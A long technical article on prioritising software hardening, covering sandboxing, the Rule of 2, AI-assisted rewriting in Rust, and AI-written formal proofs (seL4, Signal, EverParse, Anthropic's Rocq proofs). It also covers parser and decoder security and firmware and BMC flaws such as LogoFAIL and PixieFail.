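| Treatment | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | Every flaw the specification forbids | Flaws outside the specification or in the trusted base | Specifications, review and proof repairs |
| Rewriting in a memory-safe language such as Rust | Nearly all memory errors | Injection, faulty login checks and any bugs the rewrite adds | Translation, testing and moving users |
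| Sandboxing | Most of what an attacker gains from a takeover | The flaw itself, and misuse of data the code still handles | Dividing the program, plus some memory and speed |
| Compiler hardening | Some memory errors, and easy ways to exploit others | Crashes, and errors the checks miss | Rebuilding and testing |
| Removal | All of the component's flaws | Copies elsewhere | Lost features |
| Replacement | The old component's flaws | The new component's flaws | Adapting every program that calls the old one |

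Compiler hardening takes little work because developers only rebuild the program with different settings. Some settings add checks, such as whether a position lies inside its array. Others allow code to be loaded at addresses an exploit can't predict. Google reported in 2024 that bounds checks in its C++ standard library slowed its services by about 0.3% on average. Code that works with raw memory addresses bypasses these checks. When a check fails, the program stops, so the attacker crashes it instead of taking control. A crash is acceptable in an image decoder but could be dangerous in a controller that has to keep running.

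Google has also measured how much memory sandboxing adds. Since 2018, Chrome on desktop computers has put pages from different websites into separate sandboxed processes, which increased memory use by 10–13% in real use. On Android, where Chrome at first did this only for sites with logins, the increase was 3–5%. The engineering is usually a bigger burden than the memory. Developers have to split the program, and the privileged part has to check whatever the sandboxed part returns, because an attacker who controls a decoder can make it report a false image width.

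### The Rule of 2

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, uses a simple test for new code. Its Rule of 2 lists three dangerous properties, and a component may have at most two of them:

- It handles input from an untrustworthy source.
- Its developers wrote it in an unsafe language, such as C or C++.
- It runs with high privilege.

A mail server has all three risk factors if it makes thumbnails of untrusted images with a C library, under an account that can read everybody's mail. Rewriting the library in Rust would remove one factor, and so would moving it into a sandbox that returns only plain pixels. It seems fair to count a proof of memory safety the same as a rewrite, because memory errors are the reason C is a risk factor.

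The rule takes minutes to apply, but software with serious flaws can pass it. Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language, so it had at most two of the properties and would have passed. A reviewer who trusted CrowdStrike's detection rules because they came from the company itself would also have passed the interpreter behind the 2024 crashes.

### Rewriting with AI

AI has made translation from C to Rust cheap, although the results still need repair. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's translation tool, built for a DARPA programme. Arvinte and Cornelius used it on a command-line program based on libgit2, a library for managing code repositories. The tool processed about 112,000 lines of C in some 4,600 pieces, at an average of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total.

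The Rust compiler accepted the translation, with every module set to forbid Rust's unsafe features, but the program did not behave like the original. Its `git blame` command, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately because the new code compared the memory addresses of two items instead of their contents. Several file functions were empty placeholders. Fixing these problems took eight person-hours and about $6.50 of further AI use. The official benchmark script then ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave the correct output on one repository. These checks cover a small part of what the program does, so a careful owner would want many more tests before switching.

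Good tests help a great deal when AI translates code. With experts' tests as feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced translations that passed every test for 75 of 80 C projects, which ranged from 150 to 3,000 lines. Old libraries often lack such tests, but AI can write many of them. For 68 libraries, Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests that exercised a median of 91% of branches, at a median cost of $4.20 per library.

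Translation is a minor expense according to these figures. Getting maintainers to accept the new code and users to switch to it is harder. Programmes such as the Great Refactor, a plan to move widely used C code to Rust, face the same problem.

Rewriting can also make a later proof easier. Rust has strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of memory, so a proof about Rust code can skip much of the reasoning that a proof about C code requires. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust cryptography this way. AI agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose checker confirms every step. The work took 237,000 lines of Lean, about 14 for each line of Rust. The proofs established that the code is memory-safe, never stops unexpectedly and computes the right results.

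### What a proof costs

The seL4 kernel, whose proof took 20 person-years, is the usual reference for the effort of proof by hand. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the kernel's size as about 8,700 lines of C, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the proof at more than 100,000 lines. The effort comes to roughly half a working day per line of C.

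He and colleagues also show how much of that work small AI models can now do. They trained models on existing seL4 proofs, had them suggest one step at a time, and used conventional tools to repair bad steps and discard dead ends. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set drawn from seL4. Working with it reduced the experts' proof-writing by about 80%. But the seL4 team had already stated all the theorems, so this result covers only proving them.

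In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AI for both the specifications and the proofs. In its system, AlphaProof Code, one agent writes specifications with human guidance, and a team of agents writes the proofs on its own. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes applying the system to libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Five people completed the proof work in four weeks, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026). The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, and the five people wrote no proofs by hand.

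seL4 took 20 person-years and the Signal proof took 20 person-weeks, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires for every input. DeepMind's team proved ten security theorems and could build partly on earlier verification of Signal, as *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* notes. The 20 person-weeks also leave out the computing, which Google described as demanding, and presumably the development of the AI system. Chaudhuri told Wired there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

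### What the Signal proof covers

Google DeepMind's proof covers a small command-line program linked with libsignal version 0.105.4, not the whole library or the Signal app (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). The team compiled the program with the standard Rust compiler for 64-bit ARM processors and proved theorems about the resulting machine code, so a compiler bug can't undermine the proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason to verify programs compiled for the x86 processors used in most PCs and servers.

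The theorems concern conversations between two people. The attacker controls the network and the servers, and may steal long-term keys or everything one person's device has stored for the conversation. The main guarantees are:

- The opening exchange of keys stays secret, and the two sides can authenticate each other.
- Earlier messages stay unreadable if a key leaks later, a property called forward secrecy.
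- After a theft of current keys, later messages become safe again, provided that the attacker does not interfere with the next key update. This is post-compromise security.

The proof depends on about 26,000 trusted lines, of which about 18,000 are specifications and definitions and 8,000 describe what ARM instructions do. It also assumes that the basic encryption functions meet their specifications, that each person uses one device, and that the two people already have each other's correct identity keys. It doesn't cover the code that generates keys, group chats, Signal's servers, the feature that hides who sent a message, or leaks through timing or power use.

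The proofs only partly establish protection against quantum computers. One set of theorems shows that the opening exchange stays secret even from a future quantum computer, but it assumes the encryption is unbreakable. The other set covers attackers who try to break the encryption, but only with a conventional computer. Signal recently added a component meant to restore security against quantum attackers after keys are stolen, but the team proved only that adding it makes the system no weaker.

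The researchers then tested their specifications by putting two long-fixed bugs back into separate copies of the code. In each case the agents proved that the faulty program violated a security theorem. This is stronger evidence than a failed proof attempt, which might only mean that the prover stopped too soon. The theorems are therefore strict enough to exclude two real mistakes, but the team knew about both beforehand, so the test can't show that the specifications exclude every mistake that matters. The team found no new vulnerabilities in the code it verified.

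A commenter on Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) asked who was going to read six million lines of proof. Lean checks the proof, so people only have to read the 26,000 trusted lines, which are 0.4% as long. At 200 lines an hour, this would take a reader who understands cryptography, processors and Lean more than three weeks of full-time work.

### True proofs of the wrong property

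AI has sped up proof-writing more than specification, so specification has become the bottleneck. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a model invents a nonsensical proof, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Specifications have no such checker, so people still have to review them.

Suppose a project needs eight months of proof-writing and two months of specification. If AI cuts the proof-writing by 80%, that part takes 1.6 months, and specification grows from a fifth of the work to more than half. Faster proof-writing alone cannot bring the total below two months. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the same problem at a company that checked its cryptographic protocols with AI. Writing the trusted definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs, and was the main human bottleneck.

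A verified version of the compression library zlib shows how a true theorem can miss a security problem. The theorem, as given by Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, amounts to this:

decompress(compress(d)) = d, for all data d

This is the right property for someone worried about losing a backup. But an attacker can write a malformed file f that is not compress(d) for any d, and the theorem doesn't apply to f. The decompressor could run forever on f and the theorem would still be true. A useful security specification would require the decompressor to finish on every file and either return data within a size limit or report an error.

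The trusted base can also fail. kirancodes fuzzed the verified zlib and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

Some theorems are empty because their assumptions can never be true. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to translate a false statement into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system declared x to be a natural number, such as 0, 1 or 2. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and Lean can prove anything from an impossible assumption, including that 3ˣ⁺² = 51. Similarly, a proof that a login check is secure for every user with a negative ID number would be worthless if no user has one.

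AI-written specifications often have such faults. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models' specifications of real distributed systems had almost perfect syntax but matched the code only about 46% of the time. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Having a second model judge the specifications is not enough, since AI judges in a third study missed a quarter of the bad ones. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, but the figures come from other researchers.

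A reviewer can catch many of these errors without reading the proof. They can look for at least one realistic input that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, put old bugs back to see whether the theorem fails, and run the program and its formal model on the same random inputs. Cryptography is easier than most software because a published standard already defines the right answers, while few billing systems or pump controllers have an equivalent document. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes specifications that its team derived from published cryptographic standards.

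### A decision procedure

These steps put quick treatments before slow ones, so that a component isn't left exposed while experts work on a proof.

1. Remove what nobody needs, including unused file formats and old versions of protocols.
2. Turn on compiler hardening for the C and C++ code that stays, and test that a failed check can't cause a dangerous stop.
3. Apply the Rule of 2. If the component has all three properties, get rid of whichever is cheapest to change. For a library inside a larger program, that is usually its privilege.
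4. Work out what an attacker could still do. If memory errors are still the main danger, look for a memory-safe replacement. If there is none, consider a rewrite, but write the tests first.
5. Consider a proof if a wrong answer from the component would do the harm, or if the component is itself the barrier that protects everything else. Somebody who knows the system has to be able to state the property, and users have to be willing to run the verified version.
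6. Recalculate the priority from the risk that is left.

For step 5, size and reach also matter. astrangeattractor considers widely used codebases under 200,000 lines the lower-risk targets for proof, if there is a concrete plan for adoption. Apple had an unusually strong case for verifying its cryptographic library, which runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. A critical bug there could affect every app that depends on the library, and Apple can deliver the verified code in its own updates.

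Step 6 can reorder the whole list. The messaging app's image decoder, discussed earlier, has a 30% chance of exploitation and a $200 million loss if exploited, so its expected loss is $60 million. The shares below are invented, and each applies to the risk remaining after the previous treatment.

| Treatment, in order | Share of remaining risk removed | Effort in person-months | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per person-month | Expected loss left |
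| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler hardening | 20% | 1 | $12.0 million | $12.0 million | $48.0 million |
| Sandboxing | 70% | 4 | $33.6 million | $8.4 million | $14.4 million |
| Proof of memory safety | 60% | 40 | $8.6 million | $0.22 million | $5.8 million |

Without the other treatments, the proof would have prevented $0.9 million in losses per person-month, compared with $0.25 million for the grid operator's command checker. After five person-months of hardening and sandboxing, the proof prevents slightly less per person-month than the checker, so a team that ranked its proof projects before doing that work would have started with the wrong one.

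### Six components

The table applies the procedure to six typical components. The choices assume that each is in C and has no special protection yet.

| Component | Start with | Then | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image decoder in a messaging app | Sandboxing | Replacement with a memory-safe decoder | It needs only a file and returns only pixels, so it is easy to isolate. Most of its likely flaws are memory errors. |
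| DNS resolver, which looks up internet addresses for names | Replacement or rewriting in a memory-safe language | Proof of the rules for accepting and storing answers | A sandboxed resolver can still give false addresses, because giving addresses is its job. |
| Authorisation engine, which decides who may do what | Proof that it allows a request only when a policy does | Review of the policies | One wrong "yes" can do all the harm, and a sandbox can't prevent it. The logic is small and can be stated precisely. |
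| Device bootloader, which starts the operating system | Removal of unused ways to load software | Proof of the signature check and of all code that reads data before it | It runs before any sandbox exists, and some devices can't receive a repair. |
| Abandoned compression library | Sandboxing, and removal where possible | Replacement with a maintained library | Nobody is there to repair proofs or release a rewritten version. |
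| Safety controller, which shuts down dangerous machinery | Removal of network connections it doesn't need | Proof of the shutdown logic | A crash may itself be dangerous. Engineers can often state the rule in a sentence, such as "close the valve above this pressure". |

The authorisation engine is the clearest candidate for proof. Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing access policies with an engine that evaluates them, is a precedent. According to de Moura, its developers took 18 person-days to prove the soundness of its validator, which checks policies for errors before use. Soundness means roughly that a policy the validator accepts won't fail with a type error, such as comparing a name with a number, when the engine runs it. The policies still need review, because one that gives every contractor access to the payroll can pass that check.

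The abandoned library is the hardest case, because a company may depend on it through a product that the company can't change. If one of the library's users agrees to maintain it, an AI-assisted rewrite becomes reasonable. Without a maintainer, even a free proof would soon apply only to an old version of the code.

The choice for the image decoder may change soonest. Memory safety needs almost the same specification for every decoder, so most of the effort is work that AI can reduce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) already reports security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. If the decoder's proof took 4 person-months instead of 40, it would prevent about $2.2 million in losses per person-month, even if the decoder were already sandboxed. The same advance would help less with the command checker if most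 of its 200 person-months went into agreeing which commands are safe to send to a power grid.

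## Parsers and decoders

The messaging app's image decoder is typical of the code that teams choose to verify first. Parsers and decoders take data directly from strangers, and many are old C code. They usually have a published format that a team can use to write a specification, and they are small compared with the products that contain them. By the rough formula for proof effort, a 5,000-line decoder would take five person-years to verify without AI.

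Poor parsing of attacker-controlled input is a leading source of security flaws, according to *3DGen* (2024), a paper on generating parsers with AI. In 2019, developers fixed an out-of-bounds memory access in the Linux kernel's TCP header parser, which handles most internet traffic on Linux machines and had been in the kernel for nearly 20 years. According to *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022), programmers still write such code by hand because one field in a binary format often determines the size or meaning of another, and few parser generators can handle that.

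### One decoder in many products

Apple and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported the 2023 flaw in libwebp, which decodes images in Google's WebP format. Chrome, Edge and Firefox all contained the library. So did Slack, Discord, Signal's desktop app and other desktop programs built on Electron, a framework that packages Chrome's engine with an application. Each supplier had to release its own update, so someone who had updated their browser might still have several vulnerable copies of libwebp on the same computer. Google first recorded the flaw as affecting only Chrome. About two weeks later, it filed a second entry for libwebp itself, then withdrew that entry as a duplicate and widened the first to include libwebp.

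To decompress an image quickly, libwebp builds lookup tables from a description in the file. It reserved enough memory for the largest tables a valid file could need, but it started building them before it had fully checked the description. The fix was to check the description first. Google had fuzzed the library for years without finding the flaw, probably because random changes to a file almost never produce the unusual description that triggers it. A proof of memory safety would have had to cover every possible description, including that one.

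### Recognise first, then process

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a school of research that treats a program's valid inputs as a language with a grammar. Its main rule is that a program should check an entire input against the grammar before acting on any part of it.

Suppose a payment server receives a message that lists three transfers, and the third entry is malformed. If the server makes each transfer as it reads it, it will move money twice before it finds the error. It must then rely on error-handling code, which developers seldom test. A server that checks the format of the whole message before acting on it would reject the message before any money moves. *RecordFlux* (2019), which presents another language for describing message formats, uses the term "shotgun parsers" for code that mixes parsing with processing.

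The separation also makes proofs easier. The grammar is the recogniser's specification, and the code behind the recogniser only has to handle valid input. A proof about the payment code, for example, can assume that a message with a stated count of three transfers contains three.

LangSec also gives a reason to prefer simple formats. A short program can check a message made of fixed fields and lists with stated lengths. But PDF files can contain JavaScript, and no checker can determine what every possible script will do.

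The rule has limits. A video player can't wait for the end of a film before showing the beginning, so it has to recognise one frame at a time. Valid input can also be harmful. The strings that triggered Log4Shell were ordinary text, so a recogniser for text would have accepted them.

### How EverParse generates a parser

EverParse, a tool developed at Microsoft, generates verified parsers from descriptions of formats. Its description language for binary formats is called 3D. A message with a two-byte length field and at most 256 bytes of text would look roughly like this:

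```
typedef struct _Message {
  UINT16 length { length <= 256 };
  UINT8  text[:byte-size length];
} Message;
```

A format description for EverParse can limit a length field with a condition in braces, then require the text that follows to be exactly that long. According to Microsoft's *EverParse*, the tool uses this description to produce a formal specification and an implementation in F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs. F* checks that the implementation meets the specification. EverParse then outputs C code, which developers compile into their product in place of the old parser.

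*Programming with Proofs* (2020), a set of slides on the project, lists what the proofs establish:

- The code is memory-safe.
- Its arithmetic never overflows. Suppose a header gives a count of four-byte items, and the parser multiplies the count by four to check that they fit. In 32-bit arithmetic, a count of 1,073,741,824 gives zero, so a careless check would pass.
- It parses exactly the messages that match the description and rejects all others.
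- It has no double fetches. A double fetch means reading the same value twice from memory that somebody else can change, so that the value checked may differ from the value used.

EverParse can also generate the code that writes messages. Microsoft then requires two equations to hold:

parse(serialize(m)) = m, for every message m

serialize(parse(b)) = b, for every valid string of bytes b

The first equation resembles the theorem about the verified zlib. The second means that a message has only one valid encoding. If a format allowed both "5" and "05" for the same number, parsing "05" and writing the result out again would give "5", so the equation would fail. Having only one encoding matters for signed messages because some programs recognise a message by its exact bytes, and an attacker could confuse them with a second encoding of the same content.

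### EverParse in Hyper-V

Hyper-V is the hypervisor in Windows and in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Its virtual switch passes network packets between the virtual machines, or guests, and the outside world. A malicious guest could send malformed packets to try to break out into the host. Some guests exchange data with the host through shared memory for speed, but a guest could then change a length field just after the host checks it. The proof that the parser never fetches the same data twice rules out that attack on it.

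By 2022, verified parsers generated by EverParse had been in the Windows kernel for a year. Swamy and colleagues report that the parsers replaced handwritten code for nearly 100 kinds of message in four protocols. Every network packet that passes through Hyper-V now goes through them, so they have to be fast. EverParse generates their 30,000 lines of C from about 6,000 lines of format descriptions. Verification takes 82 seconds, so developers can repeat it whenever they change a format.

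People still had to write those 6,000 lines. Slides by Tahina Ramananandro, one of EverParse's developers, say that experts must still learn how the format works, describe it, and fit the new parser into existing code. But Ramananandro told the LangSec Workshop that verified parsers for binary data are a "sweet spot" for hardening software, because they have a high impact and require little effort from users. EverParse has also worked for TLS and QUIC, which protect web traffic, for X.509 certificates, and for ELF, the format of Linux programs. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) extends this work to CBOR, a compact data format, and to COSE, which adds signatures and encryption to CBOR.

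A format's written standard is rarely ready to use as a specification, because it may consist of prose, packet diagrams and sample files that don't quite agree. *3DGen* uses AI to help turn such material into a description in the 3D language, so developers don't have to learn the language themselves. Someone who knows the format still has to check the result.

### Decoders that also compute

A packet parser mostly checks fields and lengths, but an image or file decoder also has to decompress data, and a description of the file's layout doesn't cover that step. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) describes building a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a widely used compression format, to try automating its proofs with AI models.

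Part of Zstandard works as a state machine. Each state gives the decoder a symbol to output, a number of bits to read from the file and a baseline to which it adds those bits. The sum is the next state. Langley's example has 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and five of them output the symbol B:

| Current state | Bits to read | Baseline | Possible next states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4–7 |
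| 5 | 2 | 8 | 8–11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 12–15 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |

Together these cover every next state exactly once, so B can come before any other symbol and the decoder never looks outside the table. For memory safety, a proof has to show for every state that

baseline + 2^bits − 1 ≤ 15

If one state had a baseline of 13 and read two bits, the decoder could reach state 16, which doesn't exist. The file contains only the symbols' probabilities, and the decoder builds the table from them. The proof therefore has to show that the inequality holds for every list of probabilities the decoder accepts, including lists that no legitimate compressor would write. The libwebp flaw was in the same kind of table-building code.

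Langley had to read one part of the Zstandard specification half a dozen times to understand it. But a decompressor's internal safety rules are often short, and AI can do much of the tedious work of proving that they hold.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, found a way to verify old C libraries without writing a new specification for each. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed, to fuzz open-source projects continuously. Each project supplies test harnesses that should run without crashing on any input, and Anthropic and Theorem turned that expectation into a statement to prove:

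for every input x under 64 MB, harness(x) exits normally

Exiting normally means no crashes, no memory-safety errors and no failed assertions (checks the programmer wrote into the code). Some harnesses have assertions about results, for instance that data is unchanged after compression and decompression, and a proof about such a harness covers those too.

They compiled each harness and its library into a program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a simple instruction set. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then wrote a proof about the compiled instructions in Rocq, a proof language like Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked it. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*,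 2026), nearly 28 times as many as AlphaProof Code wrote for Signal. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proof for one program at about 600,000 lines for 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

Verifying cJSON, a small library for the JSON data format, involved 391 lines of C. At seL4's rate of half a working day per line, an expert would have needed about 195 working days. The formula based on the square of the code's size gives only about eight. It probably underestimates the work for small programs, since even a short proof needs a model of the processor and a statement of the property. Even at eight days each, 239 proofs of this size would take one expert more than seven years.

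For AI-written proofs, the main running cost is tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. Assuming that a line of Rocq averages 12 tokens and a million tokens cost $25, writing out 180 million lines once would cost roughly $54,000, or about $440 per library. But a model also uses tokens to read code, reason and make failed attempts. If it used 20 tokens for each token in the finished proofs, the total would be about $1.1 million, or $8,800 per library. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly for years, so the same proofs should become cheaper. A library's owner would still have to pay for any expert time spent on its harnesses and patches.

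### Bugs found by failed proofs

Attempting a proof can also reveal bugs. Wherever the program writes to an array, the prover has to show that the position is inside the array. If it can't, either the proof needs another fact about the program, or some input causes a write outside the array. Trying to construct that input often shows which is the case.

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs this way that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. Some had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic. The bugs included a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. The flaw had remained even though the first open-source census marked expat as especially worrying in 2015 and the library had long been fuzzed.

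Anthropic is publishing proofs for the targets that needed no code changes, and specifications for those that Claude could not prove. For a target that needed changes, a proof can cover only the repaired code, so anyone who relies on the proof has to check that their copy contains the repair.

### What the proofs leave open

The guarantee covers only crashes, so a decoder that returned a black square for every image could satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In a few cases, the October project proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code meets the published standard for that format. It also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that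 the interpreter follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard one. The two gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the remaining cases, around 850, were known edge cases.

The proofs also cover only the entry points that have harnesses. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small function reads four bytes from memory without checking that four bytes are there. The packet parser that calls it always checks first, so a proof that starts from the parser succeeds, as long as the program gives the packet's true length. But the small function is public, and if another application calls it directly with only two bytes, the function reads outside that application's data.

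Sun and colleagues built a system that makes such hidden requirements explicit:

1. An AI agent proposes a rule for calling the function, at first only that the address must not be empty.
2. A bounded model checker, a tool that examines every possible run up to a fixed number of steps, finds a case that obeys the rule but has fewer than four bytes.
3. The agent checks whether any caller in the program could produce that case. None can, so it tightens the rule to require four readable bytes.
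4. The checker confirms that the function is safe under the new rule, then uses the rule to check its callers.

The system found confirmed defects in libraries that OSS-Fuzz had already tested heavily. Its results hold only up to the chosen number of steps, so they are weaker than the Rocq proofs. But the list of rules can help analysts see which functions other applications can call safely.

The modelled computer also differs from real ones. The proofs assume a program that runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time), has a fixed amount of memory, and contains its own copy of every library it uses. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, as a separate file. The Rocq proofs used musl, a simpler alternative. A proof for RISC-V is good evidence about the shared C source, but a compiler can turn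 the same source into faulty x86 code, and glibc can contain bugs that musl doesn't.

The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have gone beyond the RISC-V limit. On 30 October 2026, Leip announced what they believe is the first published proof to cover an x86 Linux program built with glibc from launch to exit. The project began in mid-September. Before a simple program's own code starts, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. The version of glibc's string-comparison routine that the team had to analyse has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in musl's.

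Zellic's proof still assumes a single-threaded program with a built-in copy of glibc, running on one specific processor model. It also doesn't rule out a crash during start-up. It shows that proofs about x86 programs are feasible, but it doesn't extend the results for the 123 libraries to x86.

### Choosing among parsers

The first parsers to verify should be those that run before login and without user action, such as parsers for packet headers or automatic thumbnails. Among these, proof helps most where sandboxing is hard. A browser can sandbox its image decoder to satisfy the Rule of 2, but a kernel can't easily sandbox its packet parser, and boot firmware parses images before any sandbox exists.

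The next consideration is what already exists to prove against:

| What the team has | Good first attempt |
| --- | --- |
| A format made mostly of fields and lengths, with a written standard | Generate a replacement with EverParse |
| An old decoder with good fuzz harnesses | Prove that the existing code doesn't crash, then prove correct output if errors there would do harm |
| A private format that nobody documented | Sandbox the parser and use bounded model checking while someone writes the description |
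| A format that can contain scripts | Disable the scripts and sandbox the rest |

Reach matters only if users receive the verified version. In the ranking rule, the share of risk removed is roughly a product of three shares. Suppose memory errors account for 80% of the likely attacks on a library, 60% of those arrive through entry points that the proof covers, and half of all installations run the proven version. The share of risk removed is then

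0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

Proving the remaining entry points would raise it to 0.40, while getting every installation to update would raise it to 0.48. A parser that one company ships in its own updates can therefore be a better first choice than a more popular one that hundreds of suppliers have copied.

### Recognising a finished job

A parser is finished when attackers can no longer reach an unverified version of it in the product. Someone outside the team should be able to confirm the following:

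- The proof checker accepts the whole proof on another machine, and the proof contains no steps that its writers left as assumptions.
- The statement names the entry points, size limits and processor it covers, and a person who knows the format has read it.
- The shipped program matches the one in the proof. For a proof about source code, the shipped program comes from that source and the team accepts the compiler as part of the trusted base.
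- The product has no other route to the old parser, including through copies in other libraries.
- The proof runs again before each release, and a named person is responsible for repairing it.

Microsoft's verified parsers in Hyper-V come close to this standard for the formats they cover, because they replaced the old code and every packet passes through them. For most users of the 123 libraries, the October proofs are a large part of the work, but the work is finished only when a proof covers the version, processor and entry points their products use.

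## Firmware, bootloaders and server management controllers

Image decoders and packet parsers also run inside firmware, before the operating system starts and with more privilege than it has. A flaw there can give an attacker control of the whole machine, and the owner may wait months for a patch.

### From power-on to operating system

A typical modern computer starts in stages:

1. The processor runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory (ROM).
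2. That program starts the main firmware, which prepares the memory and devices. On most PCs and servers it follows a standard called UEFI.
3. The firmware finds a bootloader on a disk or over the network, and starts it.
4. The bootloader loads the operating system's kernel and hands over control.

Two mechanisms protect this chain. Secure boot stops the machine if the next program is not on an approved list, which usually means that it lacks a valid signature. Measured boot lets any program run but records what ran, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains. Each stage computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the next program's contents, and adds it to a record that usually sits in a separate security chip:

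new record = hash(old record, hash of next program)

A malicious program can't erase its own entry, because the previous stage recorded it before handing over control. Another computer can later compare the record with the expected value.

Neither mechanism checks what an approved program does while it runs. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) reports that signature checks are the only security control applied to code during the UEFI stage.

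Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own firmware and network access. It works even when the server is switched off. Administrators use it to restart machines, change their firmware or install an operating system without visiting the data centre.

### High loss, little attention

An attacker who controls a BMC can do everything the administrator can, and some of the damage is physical. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* lists ransomware, endless restarts and voltage changes that destroy components. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove malicious BMC firmware, because the firmware is stored elsewhere. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* recounts how the security firm showed in 2019 that someone could rent a cloud server, plant such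 firmware and leave it there for the next customer. Antivirus software runs inside the operating system, so it can't detect the firmware.

The owner can do little about the firmware's code. Most PC firmware descends from a few sources. TianoCore, an open-source community, maintains EDK II, which many companies copy or adapt. Three specialist suppliers, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, sell firmware to the companies that design and brand the machines. The buyer sees only the machine's brand. A fix has to pass through every organization in this chain, and each has to test it on its own hardware. The owner then has to take the server out of service to install it.

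### Two families of flaws in boot code

LogoFAIL is a set of flaws in the code that displays a manufacturer's logo at start-up. Binarly's *The Far-Reaching Consequences of LogoFAIL* (2023) describes firmware with decoders for five image formats. Binarly's researchers fuzzed the decoders and got so many crashes that they had to automate sorting them. An attacker can put a malicious logo on the disk partition that holds the bootloader. The firmware then decodes the logo with full privileges, and secure boot doesn't stop the attack because the approved programs have not changed.

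All three suppliers had shipped flawed decoders, and Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, estimated that 95% of devices used firmware from one of them, according to SC Media. But an attacker first needs privileged access to the machine, as CERT/CC notes, and must also be able to reach the flawed decoder. The Dell machines Binarly tested contained 526 flawed decoders in total, but none was exploitable because Dell doesn't let anyone change the logo.

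Data centres often start servers over the network so that hundreds of machines can load the same system, and EDK II includes a full set of network protocols for this. In 2023, the French security firm Quarkslab made what it called a cursory inspection of that code and found nine flaws, known as PixieFail. An attacker on the same local network could exploit them without logging in, although network boot has to be switched on, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities in EDK2 NetworkPkg IP stack implementation*. In one of the flaws, the firmware subtracts 12 from a length field without checking that the field is at least 12. If a packet gives 11, the result should be −1, but the firmware uses an unsigned 16-bit number, which can't be negative, so it gets 65,535 and reads far past the end of the packet.

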